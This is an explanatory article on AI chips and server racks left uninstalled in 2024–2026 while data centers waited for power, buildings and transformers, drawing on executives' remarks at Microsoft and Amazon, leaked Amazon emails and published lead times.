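# AI chips held uninstalled while data centers wait for power, 2024–2026

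## How AI chips get from the factory to a powered data center

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design AI chips. The chips run in data centers, and their largest buyers are a few cloud companies known as hyperscalers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta), which use some of the computing capacity and rent out the rest. Even well-known AI developers mostly rent, and cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

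These companies regularly complain that they have too little capacity, and in 2026 some of them also had chips in storage. In July 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even $220 billion of capital spending that year would not let Amazon meet all the demand, and that the shortfall could last into 2027. In October Business Insider reported from internal emails that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August, and that some finished racks were waiting in warehouses because certain data centers lacked the electricity to run them. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had already spoken of chips he could not plug in.

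A company can rent out only chips that are in service, meaning installed, powered, tested and available for work. Putting a chip in service requires a building, cooling and electricity in the same place and at the same time as the chip, so a company can have more chips than it can install and still be short of capacity to rent out.

### From the packaging plant to service

Nvidia designs its chips and pays contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. The last manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a common base. The chip is then in a packaging plant and normally counts as Nvidia's inventory. Memory is scarce, and in 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

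Electronics manufacturers then mount the chips on boards, slide the boards into trays and build the trays into a rack, a cabinet of servers that leaves the factory as one system. Lenovo assembles its liquid-cooled racks in the factory and tests them again as complete racks, so that customers can deploy them directly. At this stage, it is hard for outsiders to tell who owns the chips. Nvidia often sells them to the assembler instead of the cloud company. When it does, Nvidia has recorded a sale while the chips are still on a factory floor and the cloud company that ordered the rack does not yet own them.

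Amazon used to generally take ownership of a finished rack when it reached the data center, according to Báo Mới and *Amazon milyarlarca dolarlık yapay zeka sistemini aldı ancak çalıştıramıyor*, in the Turkish business paper Ekonomim. TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason* instead reports that Amazon paid only once a rack was installed. Either way, a rack with nowhere to go stayed on the supplier's books. In 2026 Amazon introduced a process called Early Rack Receipt, under which it can take ownership earlier in the supply chain, before the destination is ready. Some of the hardware in the leaked emails may therefore have waited just as long under the old process, but as the supplier's property.

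AI chips may be stored in a warehouse between the factory and the data center. *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (Infobae, 2026) describes finished Amazon equipment held in intermediate depots until the sites can take it. *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* (IBTimes UK) reports that Amazon's spokesperson called staging finished hardware close to its destination "best business practice". Short storage like this is normal in large construction projects, but it becomes a problem when nobody knows how long it will last.

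The racks ideally go to a warm shell, a finished building with power and cooling in place. The cloud company may own the building or lease it from a developer, so the building and the racks can have different owners. Workers wheel each rack into position, fix it in place and connect it to the power supply, the coolant pipes and the network. Its chips then no longer count as stored. Engineers test the rack in place, including its connections to other racks, which can't be tested at the factory. The chips enter service after these tests pass.

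Without delays, installing servers takes Amazon roughly 15 weeks, according to internal documents described in Shopifreaks' *Amazon's internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026). Project Houdini aims to cut this to two to three weeks by using factory-built modules that arrive with racks, cabling and power distribution already inside, which would save up to 50,000 hours of electricians' work per data center. Epoch AI assumes that chips enter service half a quarter to two quarters after Nvidia records the sale, with a middle value of about one quarter. Fifteen weeks is longer than one quarter, but the two figures are consistent if crews do much of the electrical work before the GPUs arrive. Even then, there is little slack for a site that runs late.

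### Why chips and power ordered on the same day arrive apart

Nvidia does not publish how long buyers wait for a GPU. The closest available figure is for high-end memory, where *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the IEA's 2026 report, puts the wait at one to two years. Large buyers also commit well ahead. In August 2026, AWS and Nvidia announced plans to deploy two million more GPUs in 2027 and 2028.

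Data center buildings take about as long to complete as chips, or somewhat longer. Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, puts construction at one to three years. Amazon's projects in West Texas take two or three years, according to Infobae. An AWS infrastructure manager told his team that plumbers and electricians were so scarce there that the company would have to build housing for construction workers.

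Electrical equipment takes longer to deliver. A large data center needs transformers to lower the voltage of grid electricity to a level its equipment can use. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025 that found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers, 144 weeks for the units that connect generators to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear (the equipment that switches and protects circuits). By May 2026, analysts at PwC put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years, according to pv magazine (2026). Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that there was no shortage, that he could deliver a standard substation unit 12 to 14 months after approval of the drawings, and that utilities did not ask suppliers outside their usual lists. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and the magazine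 found the claim hard to validate.

The grid is the slowest part of the process. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, cite queues of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions of the United States, and waits of four to seven years for a new gas turbine. In April 2025, the IEA estimated that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

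Suppose a company had ordered everything on 1 January 2026. The dates below are arithmetic on the published lead times.

| Item | Lead time | Arrival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | November 2026 | POWER |
| High-end memory, standing in for chips | 1–2 years | January 2027 to January 2028 | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Building | 1–3 years | January 2027 to January 2029 | Mercer |
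| Power transformer | 128 weeks | June 2028 | POWER |
| New gas turbine | 4–7 years | January 2030 to January 2033 | Newkirk and colleagues |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years | January 2030 to January 2034 | IEA |
| Grid connection, slow region | over 5 years | after January 2031 | Newkirk and colleagues |

Chips delivered at the early end of the range would wait about 17 months for an average transformer. In a region with a five-year grid queue, even chips delivered at the late end would wait at least three years for a connection. These are the bad cases, though, because many sites connect to lines that already have room. The IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay only about 20% of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

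Buyers who want current chips have to commit to them a year or two ahead, without knowing whether power will be ready when they arrive. Companies do try to secure power first, and POWER reports that utilities and builders now lock in transformers earlier than they ever did. But a grid connection can slip by a year after the chips are ordered, and a buyer who turns down a delivery slot while rivals are bidding for the same hardware may not soon get another. No one can match the two dates exactly over a long grid queue either, because the chips that will be worth installing in 2031 are not yet on sale.

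A data center can also generate its own power. Newkirk and colleagues modelled this option across the continental United States, adding the value of computing lost during construction to the cost of each energy source. A solar and battery system that distributes direct current was rarely the cheapest per unit of energy, but it was the best option overall in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants could be built faster. The result depends on the value assigned to an hour of a chip's time. The IEA is more skeptical of on-site gas, which American developers are actually pursuing. It calculates that reliable supply requires building 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the load needs, and its satellite tracking found that only around a fifth of projects had begun clearing land or building.

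### The GB300 rack and the older hall

A current Nvidia system needs more than electricity somewhere in the building. The racks in the Amazon emails are GB300 NVL72s, which each hold 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). Lenovo's version has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. The switches connect the 72 GPUs through Nvidia's fast NVLink connections, which do not extend beyond the rack.

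A full rack draws at most 142 kilowatts, according to Nvidia documentation cited by IBTimes UK. Lenovo rates its own rack at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. Epoch AI uses a figure of 1,944 watts of server power per GPU, or 140 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, which is close to the other two.

An ordinary server rack draws 3 to 10 kilowatts. That range comes from *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements*, a study guide for a certification exam and therefore a weak source, but it fits the IEA's finding that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. One GB300 rack therefore draws as much power as 14 to 47 ordinary racks, all at one spot on the floor. Wiring sized for an ordinary rack cannot carry that load, and air cooling alone cannot remove the heat. Lenovo assigns 118 kilowatts of the rack's heat to liquid cooling and 18 to air, and even the air-cooled share exceeds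 the total heat of an ordinary rack. The racks are also heavy. The preceding model, the GB200 NVL72, weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*.

Spreading the rack's 72 GPUs across an old hall would break the connections that make them one machine. An owner can instead convert the hall by adding new power distribution, coolant pipes and perhaps a stronger floor, but that is a construction project with its own schedule. Spare room in an existing data center is therefore poor evidence that a stored rack can be installed there. Amazon had a different problem at some sites, which had floor space for more racks but no power for them.

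Racks of different generations are usually compared in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia GPU from 2022. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1,299 trillion, equals about 0.66 H100e. Each GPU in a GB200 rack equals 2.53 H100e, and the whole rack about 182. A GB300 rack equals about the same if its GPUs count equally, as they do in one of Epoch AI's models. The unit measures only peak speed, so an uninstalled rack counts the same as a running one.

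Newer chips also do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's figures imply that servers draw about 1,275 watts per H100-equivalent of computing with the H100 and about 725 with the GB200. An operator short of electricity therefore gets roughly 1.8 times as much computing from a megawatt by using it for GB200s rather than H100s, and if a chip waits long enough in a warehouse, the operator may install a newer one instead.

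### Stored, unpowered and idle

The press uses the term "dark GPUs" for several conditions that are worth distinguishing. Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, applies it to any purchased GPU that its owner cannot switch on or use fully, whether the cause is missing electricity, an unfinished building or a badly designed system.

A stored chip has reached its owner or its owner's supplier but has not been installed. It still has to be moved to a suitable hall, installed, connected and tested. An unpowered chip is already installed but is waiting for a substation, a utility or a cooling loop. When the power comes on, a whole hall of unpowered chips can move to testing together. An idle chip is installed, powered and tested, but has no work or no customer. More electricity would help with stored and unpowered chips but not with idle ones, which are a sign of weak demand or poor scheduling.

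Published figures often don't separate chips in storage from other chips without power. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimated in September 2026 that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips across the industry might be in storage or without power, Infobae reports, but his estimate doesn't show how much of that is in warehouses. A site's electricity use is also an unreliable guide to how many chips lack power. The IEA notes that operators fill a new data center gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, so a site that draws little power may have few chips in it yet. Busy chips also draw less than their rated power. Newkirk and colleagues put the average for large training runs at 70% to 80% of the maximum.

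A treaty or other rule that capped stored chips would first have to define which chips count as stored. If the cap covered only chips in warehouses, an owner could comply by moving racks into an unfinished hall and bolting them down, which would not change how soon they could run. Inspectors would gain something, because a rack in a known hall is harder to hide or ship elsewhere than a crate. The cap would also miss chips that are installed and powered but idle, which an owner could put to a forbidden use most quickly. It would need to specify whose chips count, too, because racks at an assembler or in a supplier's depot may not yet belong to the cloud company that ordered them, and a limit on that company's own stock would miss them.

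## What executives have said about chips they could not plug in

The best-known admission that a company held AI chips it could not run came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on the BG2 podcast on 31 October 2025. He appeared with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had just committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The host, Brad Gerstner, asked whether they agreed with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that there was no chance of a glut of computing power in the next two or three years.

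Nadella replied that nobody can really predict cycles of supply and demand. He said Microsoft's biggest issue was power, or "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". Without that, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" that can't be plugged in, adding, "In fact, that is my problem today." Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes these remarks and his explanation that Microsoft had no trouble getting chips but lacked warm shells to put them in.

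Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella begins with a hypothetical about chips "you" may have in inventory, then says "that" is "my problem". If "that" refers to the chips, Microsoft owned some it could not use. If it refers to slow construction, he may only have been describing a risk of unused chips. He says "I can't plug them in" in the same sentence that mentions the inventory, which favors the first reading. Microsoft therefore probably did have chips waiting, though the Tom's Hardware headline states as fact what he said conditionally.

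The headline also gives a lack of electricity as the cause. This differs slightly from what he said, because more electricity on the grid would not by itself have produced a warm shell. His complaint mostly fits stored chips, though it could also cover installed ones waiting for a substation.

Nadella did not say how many chips he meant, where they were or how long they had been there, and "a bunch" could mean almost any number. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,944 watts per GPU, 5,000 GB300s would fill about 70 racks and draw about 10 megawatts, while 500,000 would fill about 7,000 racks and draw almost a gigawatt. Microsoft says it added about a gigawatt of capacity in one quarter of 2026, so a backlog near the top of that range would have been an enormous problem, but Nadella's remark does not rule it out.

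### Microsoft's moving forecast

Two days before the podcast, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had told analysts much the same thing. According to Microsoft's transcript (2025), she said that for the past few years the company had not been short of GPUs and CPUs "per se" but "short the space or the power" to install them.

Hood said Microsoft had spent a lot of time building data center infrastructure, was still doing so, and was now moving its spending towards GPUs and CPUs. By her account, the buildings had begun to catch up and the company needed more chips to fill them. Nadella, however, still described the buildings as the current problem. Both can be right, because some of the chips ordered in the autumn of 2025 were for buildings that would open later.

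Microsoft's spending did shift toward short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. Hood said they made up roughly half of the $34.9 billion of capital expenditure in the quarter to September 2025. By the quarter to June 2026, the share was about two thirds of $41 billion, according to the transcript from Microsoft (2026). These shares imply that quarterly spending on short-lived assets rose from about $17 billion to about $27 billion, although higher component prices explain part of the increase. A company with a large, lasting surplus of chips it could not install would have had good reason to slow its purchases, unless it was already committed to earlier orders.

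Microsoft has also repeatedly put off the date when it expects supply to catch up with demand. Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2025 Q1 法說會逐字稿* and *微軟 (MSFT) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarize the earlier calls in Chinese. *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, from the market research company AlphaSense, summarizes the call of 28 October 2026. These summaries are weaker evidence than Microsoft's own transcripts, particularly on exact wording.

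| Date | What Microsoft was short of | When it expected relief | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Data center capacity | A better match in the second half of the fiscal year (January to June 2025) | Statementdog |
| July 2025 | Capacity, cause not specified | Limits in the short term | Statementdog |
| 29 October 2025 | Capacity; in past years, space or power rather than chips | Not before the end of June 2026 | Microsoft |
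| 31 October 2025 | Warm shells | No date | Tom's Hardware |
| July 2026 | Capacity generally | No date | Microsoft |
| October 2026 | Capacity generally, with rented GPUs arriving late | Late contracts to start in the first half of 2027 | AlphaSense |

"I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," Hood said on Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, blaming rising demand. After the call, Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*, advised Azure customers to expect the shortage to last until sometime after June 2026. It did, and a year later Hood still said that demand exceeded supply, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Executives seem more reliable about whether they are short of capacity now than about when the shortage will end.

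The delay in October 2026 was at GPU clouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips and supply some of Microsoft's computing power. Microsoft's investor relations chief, Jonathan Neilson, said in NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* that the company's capital spending of $45.2 billion was below forecast because some of this capacity was late. The published accounts don't specify whether the suppliers lacked chips, power or buildings. If they had chips but no data center space for them, Microsoft's statements about its own warm shells would not cover those chips.

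### From the loading dock to service

In July 2026 Nadella told investors that Microsoft had cut "dock-to-live times" for new GPUs by nearly 50% in its largest regions over the previous fiscal year. Dock-to-live time is how long a chip waits between delivery and going into service. In October, according to AlphaSense, Microsoft reported a further cut of about 20% in one quarter for GB300s, again in its largest regions.

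Dock-to-live presumably means the time between a GPU's arrival at the data center and its entry into service. Microsoft gave no starting figure in days. As an illustration, if it had started from the 15 weeks that Amazon's installations reportedly take, it would have got down to about eight. The measure may also miss the chips most relevant here, because a rack held in a depot until its building is finished has not reached the dock. Microsoft's most practiced crews are probably in its largest regions.

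If deliveries had been steady, halving the time from dock to service would have halved the number of chips waiting in between at Microsoft. Deliveries grew over the same year, so the number probably fell by less than half, and it may not have fallen at all.

There will always be some chips that have been delivered but are not yet in use. According to AlphaSense's account of the call, Microsoft had "docked" its first GPUs of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation by October 2026. "Docked" implies that the chips were at the data center, but not that customers could use them yet.

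### Building early and buying chips late

Microsoft also says it does not want to hold a reserve of chips. On the call of 29 October 2025, Nadella said the company would not buy one version of Nvidia's hardware and "load up for all the gigawatts we have". It buys some hardware each year so that its fleet keeps improving as chips do. A data center will house many rounds of equipment. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the depreciation period for its data centers from 15 years to 25.

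It makes sense for a company in that position to build early and buy chips late, and Hood described this approach. She said in 2025 that GPUs and other computing equipment don't "come into play" until a customer's contract starts, and in 2026 that Microsoft could "late bind" its more expensive components. If demand fell, the company would slow its purchases of GPUs and CPUs, which have shorter lead times than buildings.

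Nadella's podcast remark suggests that Microsoft can't always time its purchases, since otherwise it would never own chips it couldn't plug in. Lead times have shortened but are still not short, and Microsoft can cancel plans more easily than it can stop racks already on their way to a building that is behind schedule. Chips left uninstalled this way result from a scheduling failure, and Microsoft has a strong incentive to clear them quickly because each new generation makes them worth less.

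Such failures cost more at Microsoft's newest sites because of their size. In November 2025 Nadella showed a new data center, Fairwater 2, to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and to Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Satya Nadella* describes several Fairwater sites, each with hundreds of thousands of GB200s and GB300s. That is a large commitment to two closely related chip generations, even though Nadella prefers to spread purchases out.

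A site with 200,000 GB300s would have about 2,800 racks, and its servers would need about 390 megawatts (calculated from the figures above). If the site opened a few months late and Microsoft could not defer the deliveries, thousands of racks could go into storage. They would leave within months once the halls opened. Microsoft would probably stagger the deliveries, as Hood said it can, but when the stock depends on a few very large buildings, a delay at one of them can still make it jump in a way that a delay at one of hundreds of small buildings would not.

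### Amazon, Nvidia and the word "capacity"

Other executives tend to talk about "capacity", which covers chips, power and buildings together. Andy Jassy's remark about unmet demand at Amazon referred to computing power that customers could use, so it is consistent with the later reports of stored racks.

Users of the chips can't tell these shortages apart. An Azure customer turned away for lack of GPUs doesn't know whether the GPUs were never made or are uninstalled because a data center is waiting for a transformer. In July 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Microsoft was giving its own Copilot products chips ahead of its Azure cloud customers.

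Huang's prediction that there would be no glut was about demand, and there can be plenty of customers for chips even while chips wait for buildings. Nvidia is also the least exposed to the problem, at least in the short run, because it can record a sale long before anyone switches the chip on. If enough buyers ran out of places to put chips, they would eventually order fewer, so Huang has a commercial interest in convincing them that they won't run out.

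### What the speakers had to gain

Hood and Nadella know far more about Microsoft's hardware than any outsider does, but both were responding to worries about overbuilding. Hood made her remark about space and power after Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, asked whether the industry was in a bubble, and Nadella was answering a question about a glut. A power shortage is an attractive answer for a chief executive facing that question, because it implies that customers are waiting and that the company should build more.

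In July 2026, Moerdler asked about overcapacity again, and Nadella remarked that everyone was reading a book about 1873, the year of a financial panic that followed an American railroad boom. OpenAI had its own interest in the subject. According to Tom's Hardware, it had called on the US government to build 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, and accounts of chips that can't be plugged in help to make that case.

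But these remarks were also risky. Investors don't like to hear that a company has bought expensive equipment that is losing value unused, and customers who hear about a shortage may go elsewhere. A Deutsche Bank analyst raised that risk with Hood on the same October 2025 call. I don't think a speaker who only wanted to reassure people would have mentioned the chips in inventory, because he could have complained only about power.

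By October 2026 investors' mood had changed somewhat. *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that Meta's shares fell about 7% after it raised the low end of its spending forecast, and that Alphabet's fell more than 10% in after-hours trading when it reported negative free cash flow. Microsoft had spent less than it forecast because rented capacity was late, and NDTV Profit listed its restraint among the reasons investors were satisfied. So a company can benefit from talking about delay even when it isn't trying to answer fears of a bubble.

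Microsoft's sales offer a partial check on these statements. In the quarter to June 2026, Azure revenue grew 43%, faster than the company had expected. Hood credited more efficient use of existing processors and new capacity that entered service early, which customers bought almost at once. GitHub Copilot's switch to charging by usage also helped, and Microsoft did not say how much each factor contributed. Still, if Microsoft had mainly lacked customers, putting GPUs into service sooner would have added little revenue that quarter.

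## Reported cases of stored and delayed racks at named companies

Nadella gave no number for the chips Microsoft could not plug in. The leaked Amazon emails, dated August 2026, give dollar amounts for deliveries Amazon expected, not for racks in storage. Business Insider reported on them on 20 October, according to Báo Mới, or 21 October, according to IBTimes UK.

AWS expected the $5 billion of GB300 racks for the United States that August under its Early Rack Receipt process. One email projected roughly $3 billion more every month "for the foreseeable future". At least one team, part of Amazon's supply chain organization according to Báo Mới, had no "clear forecasted path" for moving the incoming racks into data centers.

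Amazon told Business Insider that it tracked its hardware and had an overall plan for deploying the racks. It did not say how much equipment was unused or how long it would keep buying at this rate, according to Infobae.

Amazon's denial and the email could both be accurate. The company may have had a plan for its whole fleet while the team receiving racks couldn't see the site schedules and was waiting for dates. But a receiving team usually needs to know where its racks are going next. If this team didn't know, some of the destination sites had probably lost their completion dates or never had firm ones.

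### What changes when Amazon takes ownership earlier

Under the old process, the supplier had to store and finance racks whose sites were not ready. Early Rack Receipt brings forward the change of ownership and, for some racks, the payment, according to Ekonomim. Amazon then bears the cost of any delay at the site.

This may explain why the emails projected $2 billion more for August than for later months. If suppliers were already holding finished racks for Amazon when the new process began, Amazon would have taken over that backlog first and then a steady monthly amount. The higher August figure could also reflect a large delivery that month.

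Amazon's own stock of stored chips could rise by tens of thousands in a month without anyone moving a rack, while its suppliers' stock fell by the same amount. Anyone who tracked only Amazon would see a sudden buildup, even though the combined total had not changed.

### How much hardware $5 billion buys

Nvidia does not publish rack prices. ServeTheHome (2025), a server hardware review site, used a rough figure of $3.7 million for the older GB200 NVL72. The GB300 version has more memory and computing power, so $4 million is a reasonable assumption. The true price could be higher because memory has become more expensive since 2025, though large buyers may get discounts. The table shows calculated estimates of how the amount of hardware changes with the price, using Nvidia's maximum of 142 kilowatts per rack.

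| Assumed price per rack | $5 billion (August) | $3 billion (each later month) |
|---|---|---|
| $3.7 million | 1,350 racks, 97,000 GPUs, 192 MW | 810 racks, 58,000 GPUs, 115 MW |
| $4 million | 1,250 racks, 90,000 GPUs, 178 MW | 750 racks, 54,000 GPUs, 107 MW |
| $5 million | 1,000 racks, 72,000 GPUs, 142 MW | 600 racks, 43,000 GPUs, 85 MW |

At $4 million a rack, August's deliveries would come to about 228,000 H100-equivalents if a GB300 GPU counts the same as a GB200 GPU. If the $5 billion also covered networking equipment or spare parts, the number of racks would be lower at any assumed price per rack.

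Amazon said in its results for the third quarter of 2025 that it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of data center capacity in 12 months. At that rate, adding the 178 megawatts that August's racks need would take about 17 days. This estimate is somewhat low because the 3.8 gigawatts also had to supply ordinary servers and presumably cooling.

Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $75.9 billion, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call. If August and September went as the emails projected, early receipts came to $8 billion, about a tenth of that spending.

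### Why the emails don't reveal the size of the stock

Both dollar figures are for racks expected to arrive in a given month. The number in storage also depends on how many of those racks have to wait and for how long. Báo Mới adds that the emails don't confirm that all the equipment was delivered.

The emails are consistent with very different numbers of GPUs in storage at Amazon. If 54,000 arrive each month and every one waits a week, Amazon has about 12,600 in storage at any time. At the same arrival rate, it has 72,000 if a third of them wait four months and the rest go straight to a data center. If all of them wait three months, it has 162,000, which would need about 320 megawatts to run.

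Amazon CEO Andy Jassy told investors on 29 October 2026 that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 6,200 a day, or 185,000 in a 30-day month. At that pace, crews could install a month's worth of early GB300 receipts in nine days.

Jassy's figure covers all AI accelerators, however, and Amazon installs many of its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs. It is also a company-wide average. Even if Amazon installs racks quickly in Ohio, a rack assigned to a Texas site without a substation has to wait unless Amazon can send it to Ohio. Amazon can probably redirect some racks, but only to halls with liquid cooling and spare power, and those are likely to be reserved for other racks already.

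Amazon's published plans allow a better comparison because they count Nvidia GPUs separately. In August 2026, Amazon announced two million GPUs for the following two years, or about 83,000 a month, on top of more than a million that it had planned to add starting in 2026. If the $3 billion in the emails buys 54,000 GPUs, Early Rack Receipt would handle about two thirds as many GPUs each month as Amazon plans to deploy in those two years.

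That share is too large for a process meant only for racks that can't yet be installed. The process looks more like how Amazon now expects to receive much of its Nvidia hardware. Many of these racks may therefore spend only a short time between the supplier and the data center, while a smaller number wait for power. The comparison depends on the assumed price and compares 2026 purchases with deployments in later years, so it is suggestive at best.

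### Why a company would take racks it cannot run

If Amazon paid 5% a year to finance the $5 billion and the racks had a useful life of five years, each month of waiting would cost about $21 million in financing and $83 million in lost working life, or roughly 2% of the purchase price. Storage, insurance and security would add to this.

Singh reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, was negative $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, down from positive $14.8 billion a year earlier. According to Infobae, Prashant Kalyanaraman, the AWS infrastructure manager who told his team about the shortage of plumbers in West Texas, described the AI business as deeply negative in free cash flow and expected it to stay that way for a couple more years.

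According to Business Insider, Amazon took racks early to secure them because it was competing with rivals for Nvidia GPUs and other components. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) gives the same reason. A 2% monthly cost is easy to justify if the alternative is to lose a delivery slot and wait several months for another. A supplier with limited cash would also have reason to favor a customer that pays early.

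Rising prices strengthen this motive. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon raised its 2026 capital spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because of higher memory costs. If Amazon expects memory prices to keep rising, it may be cheaper to buy a rack now and store it for three months than to buy one when the site is ready.

Amazon's retail business has also run short of GPUs, according to an internal document from December 2024 described by DatacenterDynamics. The document forecast only slight improvement by early 2025 and no help from Trainium until the end of that year. A spokesperson later said the estimates were outdated and the shortage had ended. After that experience, Amazon might prefer to have too many racks for a while.

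Demand gives Amazon another reason to hold racks. 鲍 reports that AWS had $578 billion of signed but unfulfilled contracts at the end of September 2026. Jassy said customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installed capacity, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Amazon can't fulfill contracts with racks in a warehouse, but with that many orders it would want more GPUs even without pressure from Nvidia.

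Normal staging, which is Amazon's explanation, probably accounts for part of the stock. A site with 1,000 racks to install can't accept them all at once, and crews work faster if the next rack is an hour away. Staging explains days or weeks of storage, but not the racks for which nobody could give a date.

Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, blames Nvidia, according to TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages*. He argues that the company makes large customers compete by agreeing to order more than they need, and that those who refuse risk losing their allocation. He calls this "deliberate channel stuffing". Channel stuffing means pushing more goods on distributors or customers than they can use, so that the seller can record the sales early.

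Zitron relies mainly on Business Insider's sentence describing Amazon competing for scarce GPUs, which fits ordinary scarcity as well as it fits his theory. When a seller rations a product, buyers often order more than they need because they expect to receive only part of it, and this can happen without the seller planning it. TechRadar advised "a good deal of caution" about Business Insider's report and even more about Zitron's theory. Its article includes no response from Nvidia to Zitron's accusation. Huang had said in Amazon's August announcement, two months before Zitron's claim, that demand was "running ahead of every forecast".

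In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal made the theory somewhat more plausible by reporting that Nvidia had expected to have too many components. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) cites the newspaper's description of an approaching "avalanche" of wafers and memory. Huang responded by financing smaller cloud companies and data center developers that would buy Nvidia's chips.

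The Russian technology site iXBT gives more of the Journal's account in *Nvidia сама создавала спрос на свои видеокарты?* (2026). The largest cloud companies were buying less from Nvidia as they moved to their own processors. In August 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, clashed with Huang over guarantees to customers. She got a proposed commitment to OpenAI cut from 8 gigawatts and up to $250 billion to 4.25 gigawatts and $125 billion. Huang has since resigned, and Kress is acting chief executive.

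If this account is right, Nvidia had a strong motive to push hardware onto customers in the same month that Amazon began taking billions of dollars of racks early. That would also weaken the case that Amazon had to hurry, because a supplier expecting a surplus is unlikely to turn away such a large customer for long.

But the Journal described loans and guarantees to companies that might not otherwise have been able to buy. Amazon pays for its own hardware and can use its own chips instead, so Nvidia has less power over it than over a small GPU cloud. Nvidia could also have had too much wafer and memory supply for 2027 while assemblers had too few finished GB300 racks in August for every customer who wanted one. Tangermann takes the report as support for Zitron's claim that a large share of Nvidia's chips is in warehouses, but components that Nvidia has on order are weak evidence about racks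 its customers have already bought.

Competition for supply remains the best explanation of why Amazon changed the process, and local power shortages explain why some racks then stayed in warehouses. Pressure from Nvidia may have contributed, but no published document shows that Nvidia required Amazon to take racks it did not want.

### Delays with other causes

Faults in the racks can also delay installation. In January 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia's first GB200 racks were overheating and had faulty connections between their chips, and that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 of the new GPUs in a Phoenix data center for OpenAI, which asked for older chips instead. In May, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's suppliers had solved the problems and were shipping more racks.

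The reports did not include a count of racks held back. Some of the chips probably never reached the cloud companies, because when a customer postpones an order over a defect, the chips are likely to wait with the assembler or Nvidia. A design fault affects every buyer at once, whereas a late substation leaves only one site's racks in storage. The GB200 faults disrupted four of the largest buyers in the same few months, and the repair could then have released racks to all of them together.

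In November 2025, CoreWeave, a GPU cloud that leases many of its data centers from developers, lowered its revenue forecast for the year from between $5.15 billion and $5.35 billion to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion because a developer was late in delivering a site. The customer agreed to a later schedule, so CoreWeave expected to earn most of the money eventually. The lower forecast can't be used to estimate how many GPUs were stored, because CoreWeave may have held the chips for that site, sent them to another one or asked for later delivery.

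Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished data centers in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply enough power. Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure had each developed one of the buildings, which were designed for about 48 megawatts apiece. The utility planned to complete its grid upgrades in 2028. At 142 kilowatts per rack, the two buildings together could run at most about 680 GB300 racks, slightly fewer than Amazon expected to receive in a typical month.

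A data center hall can sit empty for lack of power without anyone having chips in storage, because a tenant who knows years ahead that the building won't have power can order chips for another site. A long, predictable delay may therefore leave fewer chips in warehouses than a short, unexpected one.

| Case | Cause | Published size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 buyers, early 2025 | Overheating and faulty connections | At least 50,000 GPUs planned for one Microsoft site; no count of racks held back | Several months, with repairs reported in May 2025 |
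| Microsoft, October 2025 | Too few warm shells | "A bunch" of chips | No figure |
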